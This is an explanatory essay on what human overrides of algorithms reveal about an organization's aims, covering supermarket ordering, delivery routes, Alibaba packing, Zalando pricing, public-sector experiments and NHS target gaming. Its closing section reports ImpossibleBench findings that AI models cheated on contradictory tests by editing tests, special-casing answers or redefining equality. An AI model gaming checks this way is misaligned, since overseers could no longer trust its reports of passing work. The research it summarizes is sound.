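From the results, van Donselaar and colleagues inferred that managers were considering the cost of handling goods in the store and the extra sales a store could make by having more items in stock, both of which the system ignored. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* also reports that managers preferred to receive larger items earlier, which fits the explanation about handling.

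The data contain the predictors, but the two missing factors are the researchers' interpretation of them. For example, a manager who brings stock forward when the shelf has room may want to save a trip to the back room or make the shelf look full, and both motives predict the same coefficient for shelf space. The interpretation is convincing mainly because several characteristics together fit it and a grocer would obviously care about both factors.

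*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) interprets the study differently, citing it as evidence that managers' discretion may raise profits because they have better information. It treats conflicting objectives as a separate reason for ignoring advice. Managers probably did have information about their shelves that the software lacked, but that information alone would not have solved the problem. Even with exact unpacking times for every case, the software would still have scheduled all the cases for Friday if its cost function gave that time no weight.

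### A rule fitted to the managers

Van Donselaar and colleagues then used the regression to correct the software. Their method adjusts the automated advice as the regression predicts a manager would, given the item's characteristics. They appear to have tested their hypotheses in three of the stores and the method in the other two, which guards against a rule that fits only the stores it came from.

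The method did better than the managers it imitated. It spread the handling work more evenly, with similar average days of inventory.

A rule fitted to a manager's decisions can outperform the manager. According to management coefficients theory, which goes back to a 1963 paper by E. H. Bowman, this is because experienced managers make about the right decision on average but are inconsistent from one day to the next. In the earlier example, suppose the best choice is to bring 20 cases forward every week, and the manager alternates between 10 and 30. The average is right, but each week costs 200k more than it should because the cost grows with the square of the mistake. A regression estimates the manager's average response, so a rule based on it brings 20 cases forward every week.

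The comparison measured how well workloads were balanced, which was also one of the aims the researchers had inferred from the managers. The result therefore shows that the rule balanced workloads more consistently than the managers did, but it is not separate evidence that the chain wanted balanced workloads. A balanced workload also makes a manager's own week easier, so managers acting in their own interest would have left a similar pattern.

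It is easy to believe that the company wants this, since it pays the people who unpack the cases. Other retailers have pursued the same aim once they noticed the problem. Tesco found that its new ordering system had increased the daily variability of the workload at its distribution centers by 185 percent. Potter and Disney worked with the company to change three of the system's seven ordering methods, which covered 65 percent of sales by value. In their simulation, the variability of orders fell to about 75 percent of the variability of sales without worsening service. Tesco adopted the change.

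*Order Advancement in a Multi-Item Two-Echelon System* (ten Hagen, 2022) develops a method for deliberately advancing orders at a large Dutch chain. On the chain's data, the method halved the shortage of order-picking capacity at the distribution center without causing major problems in the stores. These companies were concerned about their warehouses, and the supermarket managers about their shops, but a retailer that cares about an even workload in its warehouses probably cares about it in its shops too.

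### Lower orders after a stockout

Averaging removes mistakes that go in both directions, but it keeps a mistake that nearly everyone makes in the same direction, such as the one described in *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*.

If a shop stocks eight ready meals on a day when twelve people would buy one, it sells eight, and its sales record leaves out the four customers who found an empty shelf. Someone who concludes that demand was eight is showing censorship bias, which means treating a capped figure as if it were the true one. Laboratory experiments had already found this bias, but it was unclear whether people who order food for a living would share it.

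The data covered 20,787 ordering decisions on 472 products, made over 12 weeks in three stores of an upmarket European supermarket chain. The products were packaged meat and chilled ready meals. In each store, one designated person ordered each product group and could accept or change the system's proposals.

Staff ordered less than the system proposed 20.7 percent of the time when a product had run out in the past week, compared with 14.6 percent when it had not. They also ordered more than proposed less often, 3.5 percent of the time compared with 6.1 percent, although one would expect them to raise orders more often for a product that had just sold out.

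This pattern could arise in several ways without any mistake. For example, after a stockout, a system that estimates lost sales may propose an unusually large order, and staff may balk at its size. The study therefore adjusted for the proposal's size, both absolute and relative to recent orders, and for the product's characteristics, the weekday and the store. A recent stockout still raised the probability of a downward change by 1.9 percentage points, or 22 percent of the average rate. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 3.7 points, so the effect could be quite small. A proposal that was large relative to recent orders was a stronger predictor, which suggests that staff also anchored on their usual orders.

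Private interest is an unlikely explanation. The staff had no budget limit and no individual targets, and the only variable part of their pay was a bonus based on the store's annual profit. A wish to avoid waste could explain why they cut orders for perishable food in general, but it doesn't readily explain why they cut those orders more often after the food had sold out and none was left to waste.

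Nobody seems to have asked the staff what they were thinking, so censorship bias remains an inference from the pattern. An employee may instead have known that a single customer had bought all the meals for a party, but the results of the orders make that less plausible as a general explanation. The study estimates a 37 percent chance of another stockout after a downward change that followed a recent stockout, compared with 15 percent after other downward changes.

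That comparison exaggerates the harm from the bias, because products that have just run out are more likely to run out again regardless of how much staff order. On the scale used by the study's model, about 70 percent of the gap comes from the earlier stockout alone, and the rest appears only when staff also cut the order.

### How a mistake becomes an aim

Suppose that a researcher who has never heard of censorship bias uses these overrides to infer how the store weighs empty shelves against waste. A standard model of ordering, the newsvendor model, supplies the link. The best order is the one for which

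P(demand ≤ order) = shortage cost / (shortage cost + waste cost)

The shortage cost is what the store loses when it is one meal short, and the waste cost is what it loses on one unsold meal. If shortages are expensive, the store should order enough to cover demand on most days.

In this invented case, daily demand averages 12 meals with a standard deviation of 3 and follows a normal distribution. The system proposes 13, and the employee changes this to 9. What the researcher infers depends on what the employee believed about demand:

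| Assumed belief about average demand | P(demand ≤ 9) | Implied weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 12, the true figure | 0.16 | A wasted meal is about 5.3 times as bad as a missing one |
| 8, the capped sales figure | 0.63 | A missing meal is about 1.7 times as bad as a wasted one |

If the employee's beliefs were accurate, they seem to have ordered 9 because they hate waste and don't much mind an empty shelf. If they mistook sales for demand, the same order shows the opposite priority. Rawat and Rust described this trade-off between preferences and beliefs, and here assuming the wrong beliefs reverses the conclusion.

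More data from the same staff would make the researcher more confident in the wrong answer. Redesigning the ordering system to match the inferred aversion to waste could also make things worse in the store. The system would order less, so the store would sell out more often and record more sales figures capped by the available stock. Staff who mistook those figures for demand would then have reason to cut orders again, and those cuts would look like still stronger evidence of an aversion to waste when the model was next fitted.

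Van Donselaar's managers and these employees both left records of a proposed quantity and a different final one, and a regression could fit both. To tell an omitted aim from a mistake, a researcher needs to know what the person could see when making the override and what happened afterwards. In this chain, the screen showed past sales, but software can correct for the missing customers by estimating lost sales. Tesco's system looked for suspicious gaps in a product's sales, estimated what the store would otherwise have sold and added that to the demand figures.

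### Which overrides to block

*Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* also tested whether the chain could screen out the mistaken overrides. It used 3,901 proposals from two other stores, dated a year after the first data. Staff ordered less than the system proposed 842 times, and 154 of those orders ended in a stockout. The table shows what would have happened if the system had refused certain kinds of reduction.

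| Reductions the system would block | Number blocked | Of these, followed by a stockout | Estimated benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than average | 549 | 111 (20%) | 0.6 |
| Larger than average | 293 | 43 (15%) | 1.5 |
| After a stockout in the past seven days | 128 | 51 (40%) | 4.3 |

The benefit is the profit on meals the store could have sold, and the cost comes from keeping or throwing away the extra stock. Blocking reductions after a recent stockout was clearly the best of the three policies. The calculation omits factors that would change the figures, such as customers buying a different ready meal when their first choice is gone.

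Even under this policy, 77 of the 128 blocked reductions had not led to a stockout. Some of those employees may have known something useful. The study suggests that a warning might be enough, which would let an informed employee go ahead. A warning would also help anyone trying to infer aims. If staff still cut the order after being reminded that sales were capped, the cut is more likely to reflect a real preference rather than a misreading.

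### Drivers who leave the computed route

A delivery driver who ignores the recommended route overrides the software dozens of times in a day. Route-planning programs usually minimize distance, time or cost. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues, 2023) lists good parking spots, gas stations, and narrow or slow streets as reasons drivers choose other routes. *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2022) adds that drivers like to repeat familiar routes and respond to conditions on the road. Parking may be an aim the software omits, a blocked street is a fact it lacks, and the preference for familiar routes could reflect either useful knowledge or habit.

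In 2021 Amazon held a public competition to learn from its experienced drivers. It released 6,112 past routes from the areas around Seattle, Los Angeles, Austin, Chicago and Boston, and contestants had to predict the order of stops on 3,052 other routes. Each route had between 50 and 250 stops, and most probably had well over a hundred. Of the 229 teams that entered, 48 qualified for the final round. The score measured how far a predicted sequence differed from the driver's, so lower was better.

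### Finding costs that explain a route

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues used inverse optimization, which starts with the route someone took and looks for costs for each leg that would make that route the cheapest, or close to it. Ordinary optimization works in the other direction, finding the cheapest route from known costs.

Let x record which legs a route uses, with 1 for each leg on the route and 0 for the rest, and let θ be the list of costs. The cost of a route is the sum of θ × x over all the legs. An obvious way to measure how badly θ explains the driver's route is to subtract the lowest cost of any route from the cost of the driver's route. If the difference is zero, the driver's route is optimal under θ.

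This measure has a useless solution. If every leg costs nothing, every route is optimal, including the driver's. The method avoids this by requiring other routes to be more expensive by a margin, which is larger for routes that have less in common with the driver's:

loss = cost of driver's route − minimum over all routes of (cost of route − number of legs on which it differs from the driver's)

The loss is zero only if every alternative costs at least as much as the driver's route plus that alternative's margin. To reduce the loss, the program repeatedly finds the route that gives the minimum in the formula, then raises the cost of legs that only this route uses and lowers the cost of legs that only the driver uses.

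Here is an invented example with a depot D and three stops, A, B and C. The initial weight of each leg is its driving time in minutes: D–A 10, A–B 6, B–C 5, C–D 9, A–C 8 and B–D 10. If direction doesn't matter, there are three possible routes. The software recommends D–A–B–C–D, which takes 30 minutes, but the driver takes D–A–C–B–D, which takes 33.

The two routes share D–A and B–C. Each step therefore adds one minute to A–B and C–D, which only the software uses, and subtracts one minute from A–C and B–D, which only the driver uses.

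| Route | Initial cost | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| D–A–B–C–D (software) | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| D–A–C–B–D (driver) | 33 | 31 | 29 |
| D–B–A–C–D | 33 | 33 | 33 |

After one step, the driver's route is the cheapest. The other two routes each differ from it on four legs, so each has to cost at least four more. After two steps, both meet this requirement, so the loss is zero and the program stops.

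The learned costs are consistent with the driver's route but may not reflect why the driver chose it. The program changed the costs of four legs, but the driver may have had no objection to C–D and simply found A–B too narrow for the van. Raising A–B alone from 6 to 10 would also give the driver's route the lowest total cost. The two sets of costs could produce different routes on a day with other stops.

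Some of the driver's dislikes would not affect the choice of route. Suppose the driver hates stop B because of a dog, and we represent this by adding five minutes to every leg that touches B. Every route has to enter B once and leave it once, so all three become ten minutes longer and their ranking stays the same. We could not learn about the dislike from any number of completed routes, because the driver never had the option of leaving B out.

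The method looks for costs that keep the average loss low, because no single set of costs will make thousands of real routes all optimal. If one driver avoids left turns and another avoids hills, the fitted costs are a compromise that may not match either driver.

### Scores in the Amazon challenge

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues applied the method to Amazon's geographical zones, each of which contains several stops. They also added penalties based on patterns they had noticed in the drivers' routes, so the program did not learn everything by itself. Their score would have placed second among the 48 finalists. The table compares their approach with two others.

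| Approach | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Winning team | Takes rules about the order of zones from past routes, then searches for a short route that respects them | 0.0248 |
| Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues | Inverse optimization with added penalties | 0.0302 |
| Wu and colleagues | Predicts the next zone from the zones before it | 0.0374 |

Wu and colleagues, who worked at Amazon's cloud-computing division, predicted routes without estimating any preferences. Their program resembles one that predicts the next word in a sentence. It estimates how often one zone has followed others in past routes and builds a likely sequence of zones, and a conventional route planner then arranges the stops within each zone. They describe the program's score as comparable to those of the top three teams. A program can therefore predict drivers' routes quite well without any account of what the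 drivers are trying to achieve.

Other results from the same team suggest that much of what the program learned was how drivers move through Amazon's own system of zones. On the training routes, visiting the zones in alphabetical order scored 0.08, which was closer to what the drivers did than the 0.11 scored by a neural network trained to find short routes. Telling the program which city a zone was in made little difference, even though Amazon used the same zone names in different places. Because the pattern holds equally well in Boston and Los Angeles, local knowledge about parking in one city can't explain it.

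### What drivers do and what Amazon wants

According to the challenge website, learning from drivers could lead to safer and more efficient routes, more satisfied drivers and better service. The score measured none of these directly, and a program that suggested a safer route than the driver's would have lost points for it.

A driver might make three changes to the computed route. She avoids an alley where vans get scratched, stops at a café where she knows the staff, and leaves an apartment block until the evening because more people are home then. The company would probably welcome the first and third changes. A model that copies her route as closely as possible will reproduce all three, and inverse optimization will assign a low cost to the street with the café.

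The data did contain one judgment from the company's side, a quality grade that the organizers gave each training route. They rated 2,718 routes high, 3,292 medium and 102 low. All the routes in the final test were high quality. These grades are better evidence of what Amazon wanted than the routes are, because they separate what drivers did from what the organizers thought of it.

The contestants used the grades mainly to choose which drivers to imitate. The winning team gave more weight to high-quality routes, while Wu and colleagues discarded the low-quality ones and treated the rest alike. To infer the company's objective, an analyst could instead compare high-quality and medium-quality routes through similar sets of stops. If the high-quality routes reliably avoided the alley but were no more likely than the medium-quality ones to pass the café, avoiding the alley would be a reasonable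 candidate for the company's cost function.

Even then, the grades would show what the organizers rewarded, which is another specified objective. A retailer or delivery company can test more directly whether overrides help by allowing them in some randomly chosen places, forbidding them in others and comparing the results.

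## Field experiments on overrides

Researchers cannot tell from past records what would have happened without an override. Staff tend to override when something unusual is going on, so the cases they change, such as the supermarket products that had just sold out, differ from the cases they leave alone. Anyone who simply compares the two groups will attribute some of that difference to the override.

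In a field experiment, chance decides which overrides take effect. Suppose a company receives 1,000 price changes from its managers, applies 500 of them at random and discards the rest. On average, the two groups should be alike in everything the managers knew, including things nobody recorded. The effect of the overrides is then a simple difference:

effect = average result where overrides took effect − average result where the company blocked them

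The company still has to choose which result to measure, and that choice limits what the experiment can show about aims.

### Box sizes at Alibaba

In Alibaba's warehouses, software tells packing workers which items to put in which box, and in what order. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, typically by taking a larger box. Algorithms of this kind are designed to make the best use of a box's volume, and they tend to ignore the delays that occur when workers can't or won't follow the instructions.

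Sun and colleagues divide the deviations into two kinds. In an information deviation, the worker has information the algorithm lacks and finds a better solution. A complexity deviation results from workers' "aversion, inability, or discretion" when an instruction is hard to carry out precisely. *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020) gives packages with many items or unusual shapes as examples.

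These definitions suggest that the two can be told apart by whether the worker's solution beats the algorithm's. If the software treats a down jacket as a rigid block, a worker who knows that the jacket squashes flat can use a smaller box, which is better by the software's own standard. A worker who gives up on fitting nine awkward items into the prescribed box uses a larger box and takes longer. But box size is only a rough guide, because a well-informed worker will also take a larger box if the database understates an item's size.

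Of the four explanations for a workaround, a missing fact explains an information deviation. Either inability or private interest could explain a complexity deviation, since "aversion" covers a worker who could follow the instruction but finds it tedious.

The revised algorithm uses a machine-learning model to predict which packages workers are likely to move to a larger box, then prescribes a larger box for those packages from the start. Sun and colleagues tested it for two weeks in August and September 2018, with 757 workers and 782,360 packages. They randomly assigned orders to the old or the revised algorithm, so differences between workers are unlikely to explain the results.

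Among targeted packages, workers switched to a larger box 29.5 percent of the time under the old algorithm and 23.8 percent under the new one. Average packing time was 4.5 percent lower under the new algorithm. The drop in switching is the less important result because it is partly true by definition. A worker who would have gone up one size now complies by using the same box, and Alibaba could eliminate such switches by prescribing its largest box for everything.

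The saving in time is harder to dismiss. It also seems too large to come only from avoided switches. If it did, a drop of 5.7 percentage points would mean that each avoided switch saved almost four-fifths of the average packing time. More likely, the larger boxes also helped workers who would have followed the original instruction, but with difficulty. This is good evidence that the old algorithm failed to account for a real difficulty in packing, and that the workers' deviations were a sign of it.

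According to Miller, the savings from fewer delays outweigh the extra cost of larger boxes, and the new algorithm could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year. The experiment doesn't show whether the workers cared about the company's costs, because they would welcome a bigger box whether they found the prescribed packing impossible or just annoying.

### Blocked price changes at Zalando

At the online fashion retailer Zalando, an algorithm sets the discounts and managers can override them. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) tested whether these overrides help the company. Three of the four researchers worked at Zalando.

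Each week the software forecasts demand for every product in every country at 15 possible discounts. It then chooses the discounts that should maximize profit while meeting a revenue target. Limits, such as a maximum weekly price change, prevent drastic changes. Category managers, who each look after a narrow range such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override its choices.

The first experiment covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. To limit the risk to the business, it included only overrides that seemed likely to do badly. The researchers ranked the proposed changes by the predicted difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the algorithm's, and kept the bottom half. They then grouped similar products and blocked the managers' changes in randomly chosen groups. The grouping was meant to make customers less likely to switch between blocked and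 unblocked products. The category managers didn't know about the experiment.

The second experiment lasted 13 days and covered 650,000 products in eight countries. This time, the researchers blocked every override in the randomly chosen groups, even those that looked promising. Managers had changed only about 7 percent of the prices, so the table covers only those products.

| Effect of blocking overrides | First experiment: bottom half | Second experiment: all | Second experiment: bottom half | Second experiment: top half |
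|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% | +14% | +14% |
| Sales | −65% | −39% | −27% | −50% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% | −21% | −51% |
| Profit | +237% | −13% (not significant) | +11% (not significant) | −32% |

In the second experiment, blocking the more promising half of the overrides cut profit on those products by about a third. Blocking all overrides would therefore be a mistake, although the first experiment on its own would suggest doing so. Huelden and colleagues conclude that Zalando should use the predicted margin to decide which overrides to block.

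The case for blocking the bottom half is weaker than the first experiment suggests. In the second experiment, the bottom half contained the same kind of override, but the gain in profit was small and could have been zero. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 9 percent to a gain of about 30 percent, far below the 237 percent gain in the first experiment. The two experiments' gains are hard to compare, though, because each is a percentage of what a different set of products would have earned under the managers' prices.

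These overrides are easy to misread as evidence of the managers' preferences. The system didn't let managers raise prices, so the fact that all their changes were cuts is not evidence that they like low prices. They also proposed the same discount in every country. A manager who cut the price of a coat everywhere may have been thinking mainly about Germany, so a model that inferred a separate preference for each country could infer some the manager never had. When the researchers blocked the overrides, prices varied more between countries, which suggests that uniform discounts are one reason some overrides did badly.

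Huelden and colleagues believe that some overrides did well because managers could go beyond the limits on the algorithm, but they did not test this. If they are right, the limits were deliberate, and managers sometimes knew when it was safe to ignore them.

### When people do better than the software

Other experiments also find that overrides reduce profits on average but help in particular cases. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a car parts retailer and found that managers' overrides significantly reduced profitability. But managers did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. New parts have little sales history, so one would expect managers' knowledge to help most there.

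In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023) modeled how each salesperson at an aluminum retailer had priced in the past, then showed the salesperson the model's price for new quotes. This raised profit by 11 percent compared with quotes priced without the model. The model had less information than the salesperson, so the gain probably came from consistency, as it did when a fitted rule outperformed the supermarket managers. In a further analysis, salespeople still did better than their models on unusual or complex quotes.

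The average can also hide differences between people. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's recommendations, using natural variation instead of an experiment. They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 percent were more accurate and fairer. Researchers who want to learn from overrides should therefore find out who made them before pooling them.

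Short experiments can miss effects that take time to appear. When a pharmacy chain let store managers set prices, the managers began doing so only after two months, according to *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing*. An experiment as short as Zalando's would have found almost no effect.

### Recent experiments in government

Two recent studies removed officials' discretion instead of blocking individual overrides. In Peru's environmental enforcement agency, team leaders traditionally assigned cases to legal analysts. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, randomly assigned 95 analysts either to keep getting cases from their team leaders or to receive a list from an algorithm. The agency wanted the algorithm to speed up the work, stop cases from expiring and balance the workload.

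Analysts whose managers chose their cases finished 44 percent of them by the end of the year, compared with 38 percent for analysts who used the algorithm's lists. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found a gap of about 5 percentage points. With so few analysts, chance could explain it (p = 0.07 in a permutation test).

The likely reason is that managers knew their staff. They gave complex cases more often to experienced analysts, a pattern that nearly disappeared under the algorithm. The losses were concentrated in complex cases. The algorithm could hardly have matched people to cases as well, because the agency ran it before hiring 34 of the analysts. So the managers were probably using information the algorithm lacked to pursue an aim they shared with the agency.

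The managers' advantage may be smaller in normal conditions, since the experiment gave them fewer analysts to consider and so more time for each. The completion rate also does not reflect whether workloads were balanced, which was one of the agency's stated aims. Ferreira and Cermeño León had planned to measure quality by counting the corrections to each analyst's work, but they could not do so. They found no clear difference in fines or appeals.

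In Senegal, tax inspectors chose half of one year's audits and an algorithm chose the rest. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues report in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (2025) that the algorithm's audits were 18 percentage points less likely to take place and detected 89 percent less evasion. An inspector who does not carry out an audit the algorithm chose has overridden it without saying so. The lower detection may mean that the algorithm chose badly, or that inspectors put less effort into cases they had not picked themselves.

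### Aims that no metric records

If a company's results get worse when it blocks overrides, the staff's decisions were evidently better than the software's by the company's measure. This suggests that the staff had better information, but it doesn't reveal a new aim, because the company was already measuring this one. At most, it can show that the software's objective left out something the company tracks elsewhere, such as packing time at Alibaba.

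When restricting overrides improves the measured results, the findings are harder to interpret. Staff who used overrides may have been making mistakes, pursuing their own interests, or serving an aim that the measure leaves out. Random assignment can't separate these explanations, because the measure would improve in all three cases. For example, a hospital that banned scanning overrides on randomly chosen wards would probably record more scans. The ban would seem to have no drawbacks unless the hospital also counted the patients whom nurses woke to scan their wristbands.

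Zalando's managers may have had an aim of this kind. In interviews, they said they sometimes cut prices to clear excess stock when a product was selling worse than expected. Blocking those cuts could raise profit for two weeks but leave the company with unsold stock at the end of the season. Huelden and colleagues do not report what happened to the unsold stock, so an override that looks like a mistake after 15 days might look sensible after a whole season. Some managers also distrusted the algorithm because they couldn't see how it worked, which is another possible explanation for the price cuts.

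An experiment can still help reveal an organization's aims if it shows decision-makers a trade-off they had not seen clearly. Suppose the products in the first Zalando experiment would have brought in €100 of revenue and €2 of profit under the managers' prices. These amounts are invented, but the experiment's percentages then imply that blocking the overrides would leave about €40 of revenue and €6.70 of profit. An executive who blocked them would give up €60 of revenue for €4.70 of profit, and so must value an extra euro of revenue at less than about eight cents of profit. An executive who refused must value revenue more highly, or care about something else, such as clearing stock. Either decision would be better evidence of what the company wants than the managers' overrides were.

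Researchers can also collect a measure that the organization lacks. In an experiment on Senegal's first digital property-tax register, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2023, *Discretion vs. Algorithms*) randomly assigned neighborhoods to valuation methods that gave officials more or less discretion, and compared the results with market values from licensed assessors. A later paper on the project (Knebelmann and colleagues, 2026, *Discretion versus algorithms*) also addresses officials' motives, attributing the gaps in performance to limited knowledge rather than collusion.

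Someone has to suspect that a new measure matters before anyone will collect it. Nurses' complaints about waking patients, for example, could prompt a hospital to count interruptions to sleep. The hospital could then allow overrides for sleeping patients on some randomly chosen wards and compare sleep, medication errors and missed doses with those on the other wards. The results would show how much sleep the overrides protect and at what risk, but the hospital would still have to decide whether the added sleep justifies the risk.

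## Gaming of rules by staff and by AI systems

When an organization rewards staff for what it measures, the figures may improve more than the work does. Staff who game a target pursue it at the expense of what it was meant to achieve, so we can't interpret their behavior the way we interpret a nurse's decision to let a patient sleep. AI systems do something similar when they pass a test without doing the task it was meant to check.

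### Ambulance times and hospital waits

In the early 2000s, the English health service published annual star ratings of its hospitals, ambulance services and other organizations. The ratings combined about 50 kinds of targets, with most emphasis on a few. Managers whose organizations scored badly risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined how these organizations responded.

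One key target was for ambulance services to reach 75 percent of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. It had existed since 1996, but in 1999–2000 some services managed only 40 percent. After it began to count toward the star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst service reported nearly 70 percent.

Some of the improvement existed only in the records. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. The number of responses normally declines unevenly as response time increases, but in the altered records it spiked at eight minutes.

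Suppose the general trend suggests that a service should have about 60 responses taking seven to eight minutes and 50 taking eight to nine, but it reports 90 and 20. About 30 calls seem to have moved across the eight-minute limit. Crews may have hurried when the limit was close, or a clerk may have changed the times. An inspector would need a separate record, such as the vehicle's location data, to find out.

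In either case, the spike shows that somebody was responding to the target. A ten-second delay matters about as much to a patient just before the eight-minute mark as just after it, so concern for patients alone would not produce a spike there. But the spike doesn't show that anyone didn't care about patients, because managers can care and also want to keep their jobs.

Services could also improve their figures without falsifying anything. Some allegedly moved depots from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people within eight minutes, although this meant longer waits for rural patients. The target was consistent with two different aims. The move may have helped if the government wanted to reach as many people as possible quickly, but it did harm if the government wanted a similar service everywhere.

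Hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and canceled operations while performance was being measured. Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within the limit. Another target gave hospitals 12 hours to find a bed for each patient admitted as an emergency, and some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. In 2004–05, official figures showed that 96 percent of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77 percent of patients in a survey said they had.

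The worst consequences were in work that no target covered. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

The targets probably did some good as well. In March 2003, almost nobody in England was reported to have waited more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10 percent of those waiting in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings. But nobody systematically audited the English data, so Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was real.

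Bevan and Hood (2006) distinguish four kinds of motive among people subject to targets. "Saints" report their own failures, and "honest triers" neither volunteer their failures nor manipulate the figures. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the goals behind the targets but game them when they have a reason and an opportunity. "Rational maniacs" reject those goals and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. Gaming is therefore poor evidence that staff disagree with the organization's aims. Staff may also game a target because they can't meet it honestly, for example when a service has too few ambulances.

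### Amazon's warehouse managers

In July 2026 Business Insider reported that managers in Amazon's warehouses were bypassing software that recommends where employees should work. One of the tools, Full Facility Load Balancing, checks staffing every few minutes and suggests moving people from overstaffed areas to busier ones. Internal documents projected that the tool could save nearly 7 million hours of labor and $193 million a year, according to a newsletter's summary of the report, Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026).

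According to the Chinese summary *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (凤凰网, 2026), Amazon managers complained in internal messages that the software overreacted to brief dips in the number of packages, pulled people away from urgent work and could not distinguish strong workers from frail ones. Shortly after Amazon first tested enforcing the software's recommendations, one manager asked for enforcement to be turned off immediately and promised to explain later. A product manager suspended it within minutes.

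Amazon's planners, by contrast, wrote that manual changes and old habits could weaken even the best model unless the system enforced its recommendations. Their documents also described overstaffing, the use of loopholes, and "hidden hours", which managers concealed by editing time records. One document gave "hard enforcement" as the goal for 2026.

Amazon says the premise of the report is wrong. According to its spokesperson, the company is testing the tools at a small number of American sites, managers still make the final decisions, and the quotations come from an early planning document about isolated problems. The spokesperson added that the messages came from a few managers in a channel for feedback on the pilot. A feedback channel will contain many complaints, so the messages can't show how common the problems were, but they can show what kinds there were.

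Each of the four explanations for a workaround fits something in the reports:

| Explanation | Reported example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | The software doesn't know which workers are good at a demanding job | Overrides work better when managers know their teams well |
| Inability | Workers temporarily can't take new assignments while two systems synchronize | Overrides are concentrated at those times |
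| Omitted aim | Staffing changes left packages circulating instead of being processed the first time | Overrides reduce repeated handling, even if they use more hours |
| Private interest | Managers kept extra people to protect output in their own areas | Overrides help the manager's area and slow down others |

The example of the circulating packages might belong in another row. The software may already penalize repeated handling but have predicted it badly, in which case it lacked a fact, or its objective may reward only saving labor, in which case the objective leaves out an aim. The reports don't describe the objective, so we can't tell which.

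The hidden hours look most like private interest, because a manager who edits a time record presumably expects someone to object to the real hours. But a manager who is convinced the work needs more people and has given up arguing about it might do the same. Hidden hours could also make the software look better than it is, because planners who see 50 hours recorded for a job that took 55 will conclude that 50 were enough.

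The planners also argued that they could not measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its recommendations. They have a point, but enforcing the recommendations everywhere would leave nothing to compare the results with. In a field experiment, Amazon could enforce them on randomly chosen shifts and measure late packages and repeated handling as well as hours. One of Amazon's measures of success for 2026 was fewer manual changes to staffing, but enforcement would reduce those changes even if the software were bad.

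It is also unclear what role Amazon wants managers' judgment to play. The spokesperson said the tools give managers better information, while the planning documents describe limits on how far managers may depart from the recommendations. Amazon may have changed its plans, or different parts of the company may want different things.

### How AI researchers define gaming

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) credits the term "specification gaming" to a 2020 article by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, who pointed out that such behavior was common in reinforcement learning.

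In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues gave a formal definition. It involves a true objective, R*, and a proxy, R̂, which is what the system is scored on. The proxy can be hacked if there are two ways of behaving, A and B, such that

R̂(B) > R̂(A) but R*(B) < R*(A)

Switching from A to B then improves the score but makes the real result worse. Hospitals made this kind of switch when they delayed follow-up eye appointments to see more new patients. We can say so because nobody doubts that the health service wanted to prevent blindness. The definition is harder to apply to the ambulance depots, because we would first have to know how much the government cared about rural patients.

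In an experiment, researchers avoid this difficulty by designing the task themselves. If they make their intention clear enough, they can measure how often a system departs from it.

### Tests that contradict the task

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests for existing programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. One task was to count the numbers in a range that met certain conditions. The correct answer for one range was 2, but the altered test required 3. In another version, the researchers kept the original test and added a second one that contradicted it. They told the AI models to follow the written instructions and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any model that passed had cheated.

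OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of tasks with one altered answer and 54 percent of tasks with contradictory tests when the tasks were based on SWE-bench, a set of realistic problems involving many files. When they were based on LiveCodeBench, a collection of simpler problems, it cheated on only 2.9 percent of tasks with one altered answer. Some models edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote code that recognized a particular test and returned the expected answer, or changed what "equal" meant so that every comparison succeeded.

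The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often the models cheated. With the loosest wording, GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o3, cheated on more than 85 percent of the simpler problems with contradictory tests. That wording told them both to follow the specification and to "pass all tests". They couldn't do both, so a model that passed the tests was still obeying half of its instructions. But the rate stayed above 85 percent when the researchers removed the demand to pass the tests. With the strictest wording, it fell to 1 percent for GPT-5 and 33 percent for o3.

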